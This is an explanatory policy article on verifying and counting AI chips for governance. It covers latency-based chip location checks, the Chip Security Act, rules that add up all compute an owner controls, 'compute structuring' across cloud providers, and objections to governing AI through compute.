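A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Nvidia's H100 already has security hardware that might support this method.

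This method is better suited to export controls than to finding small sites. It could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was not in Beijing. But network delays make the measurement imprecise, so it would probably not show whether 10,000 chips in Texas were in one building or a hundred. Rahman is more optimistic and expects that authorities could use reported locations to track down the parts of a secret network. He adds that a large number of chips suddenly going unreported would itself be a warning.

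The industry disagrees about whether it can meet such a requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, that they could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

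In mid-November Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence budget law. The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a signal from the chip or on-site audits. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill calls the audits "periodic" and doesn't require them to be unannounced, so owners could move chips before inspectors arrived. More importantly for dispersal, the requirement covers chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, so an American company could spread its chips over a thousand sites at home without coming under it.

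Location checks give owners less privacy than a register that they update every few months, because the authorities could check a chip's location at any time. Some designs would also disable a chip if its location could not be verified. Governments that buy American chips may refuse to give the US government the power to disable them, even if they don't object to reporting where the chips are.

Older chips are a problem here too. Rahman says location checks can't be added to chips that lack suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls them. More ambitious features, such as a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, the thresholds these meters would enforce may be too high because of changes in training methods.

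### Adding up an owner's sites

A government could instead count all the chips one company controls, wherever they are. Baker and colleagues do this by treating them as one large cluster. The draft treaty combines separate sites only if they have fast connections or work together. The difference matters most for companies that run trained models, because copies of a model can work separately. A company with 1,000 unconnected sites, each with 15 H100-equivalents, would have nothing to register under the treaty but would be well within Baker and colleagues' definition.

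A rule for owners could start soonest because it needs no new technology and works for chips of any age. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing already know what they have, and the new American export rules for Chinese customers also count linked data centres together. It would not depend on control of the chip factories, so it would survive if China or another country built its own supply chain, at least for companies under the regulating government's authority. Its main weakness is that a dishonest owner could divide its chips among companies that appear unrelated. Regulators would need to know who ultimately controlled each company, as banks must when they check for money laundering.

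A rule that added up only the computing a company owned would also miss most of what OpenAI and Anthropic use, because they rent it. A developer could also rent from several cloud companies at once, so that none of them saw the whole training run. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", after "structuring" in banking, in which a customer splits a large deposit into many small ones to avoid having it reported. Low-communication training makes compute structuring easier.

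Splitting a training run among cloud companies, known as compute structuring, doesn't change the run's legal size. A model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train is over the European threshold whether its developer used one cloud company or ten. But if the developer reports nothing, each cloud company sees only a customer with a moderately large order. Software that recognises AI training from power and network use was 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but is less accurate when several providers share the work. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise what they are doing.

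Cloud companies could detect much of this by checking customers' identities and pooling their records. They would need to share only each customer's name and chip-hours, without looking at any code or data. A regulator could add up the totals and ask questions when a customer approached a threshold. Cloud companies may not want to reveal their customers to one another, so a government agency would be better placed to combine the records. A customer could still avoid the system by using a provider in a country that didn't take part, or by owning its chips.

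### Would governments have to control all computing?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects to governing AI as a single technology. In his view, AI is one use of a worldwide system of chips, networks, data and software, so governing it that way would require an unrealistic degree of control over computing in general. He would regulate particular uses of AI instead.

None of the rules in the table would cover a laptop or an ordinary company server, and few people own even 16 H100s. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on small users. Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. As long as the best models require enormous numbers of chips made by a few factories, governments can control access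 to those chips without controlling every computer.

Mueller's objection is stronger if the aim is to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach for decades. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that, without limits on research, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that governments might be unable to monitor them and would be wrong to try. They propose restricting the research, which requires governments to monitor scientists as well as chips. Baker and colleagues, whose aim is more modest, doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent a given ability from spreading. They would use verification to monitor the newest models while governments and companies prepare defences against what those models can do.
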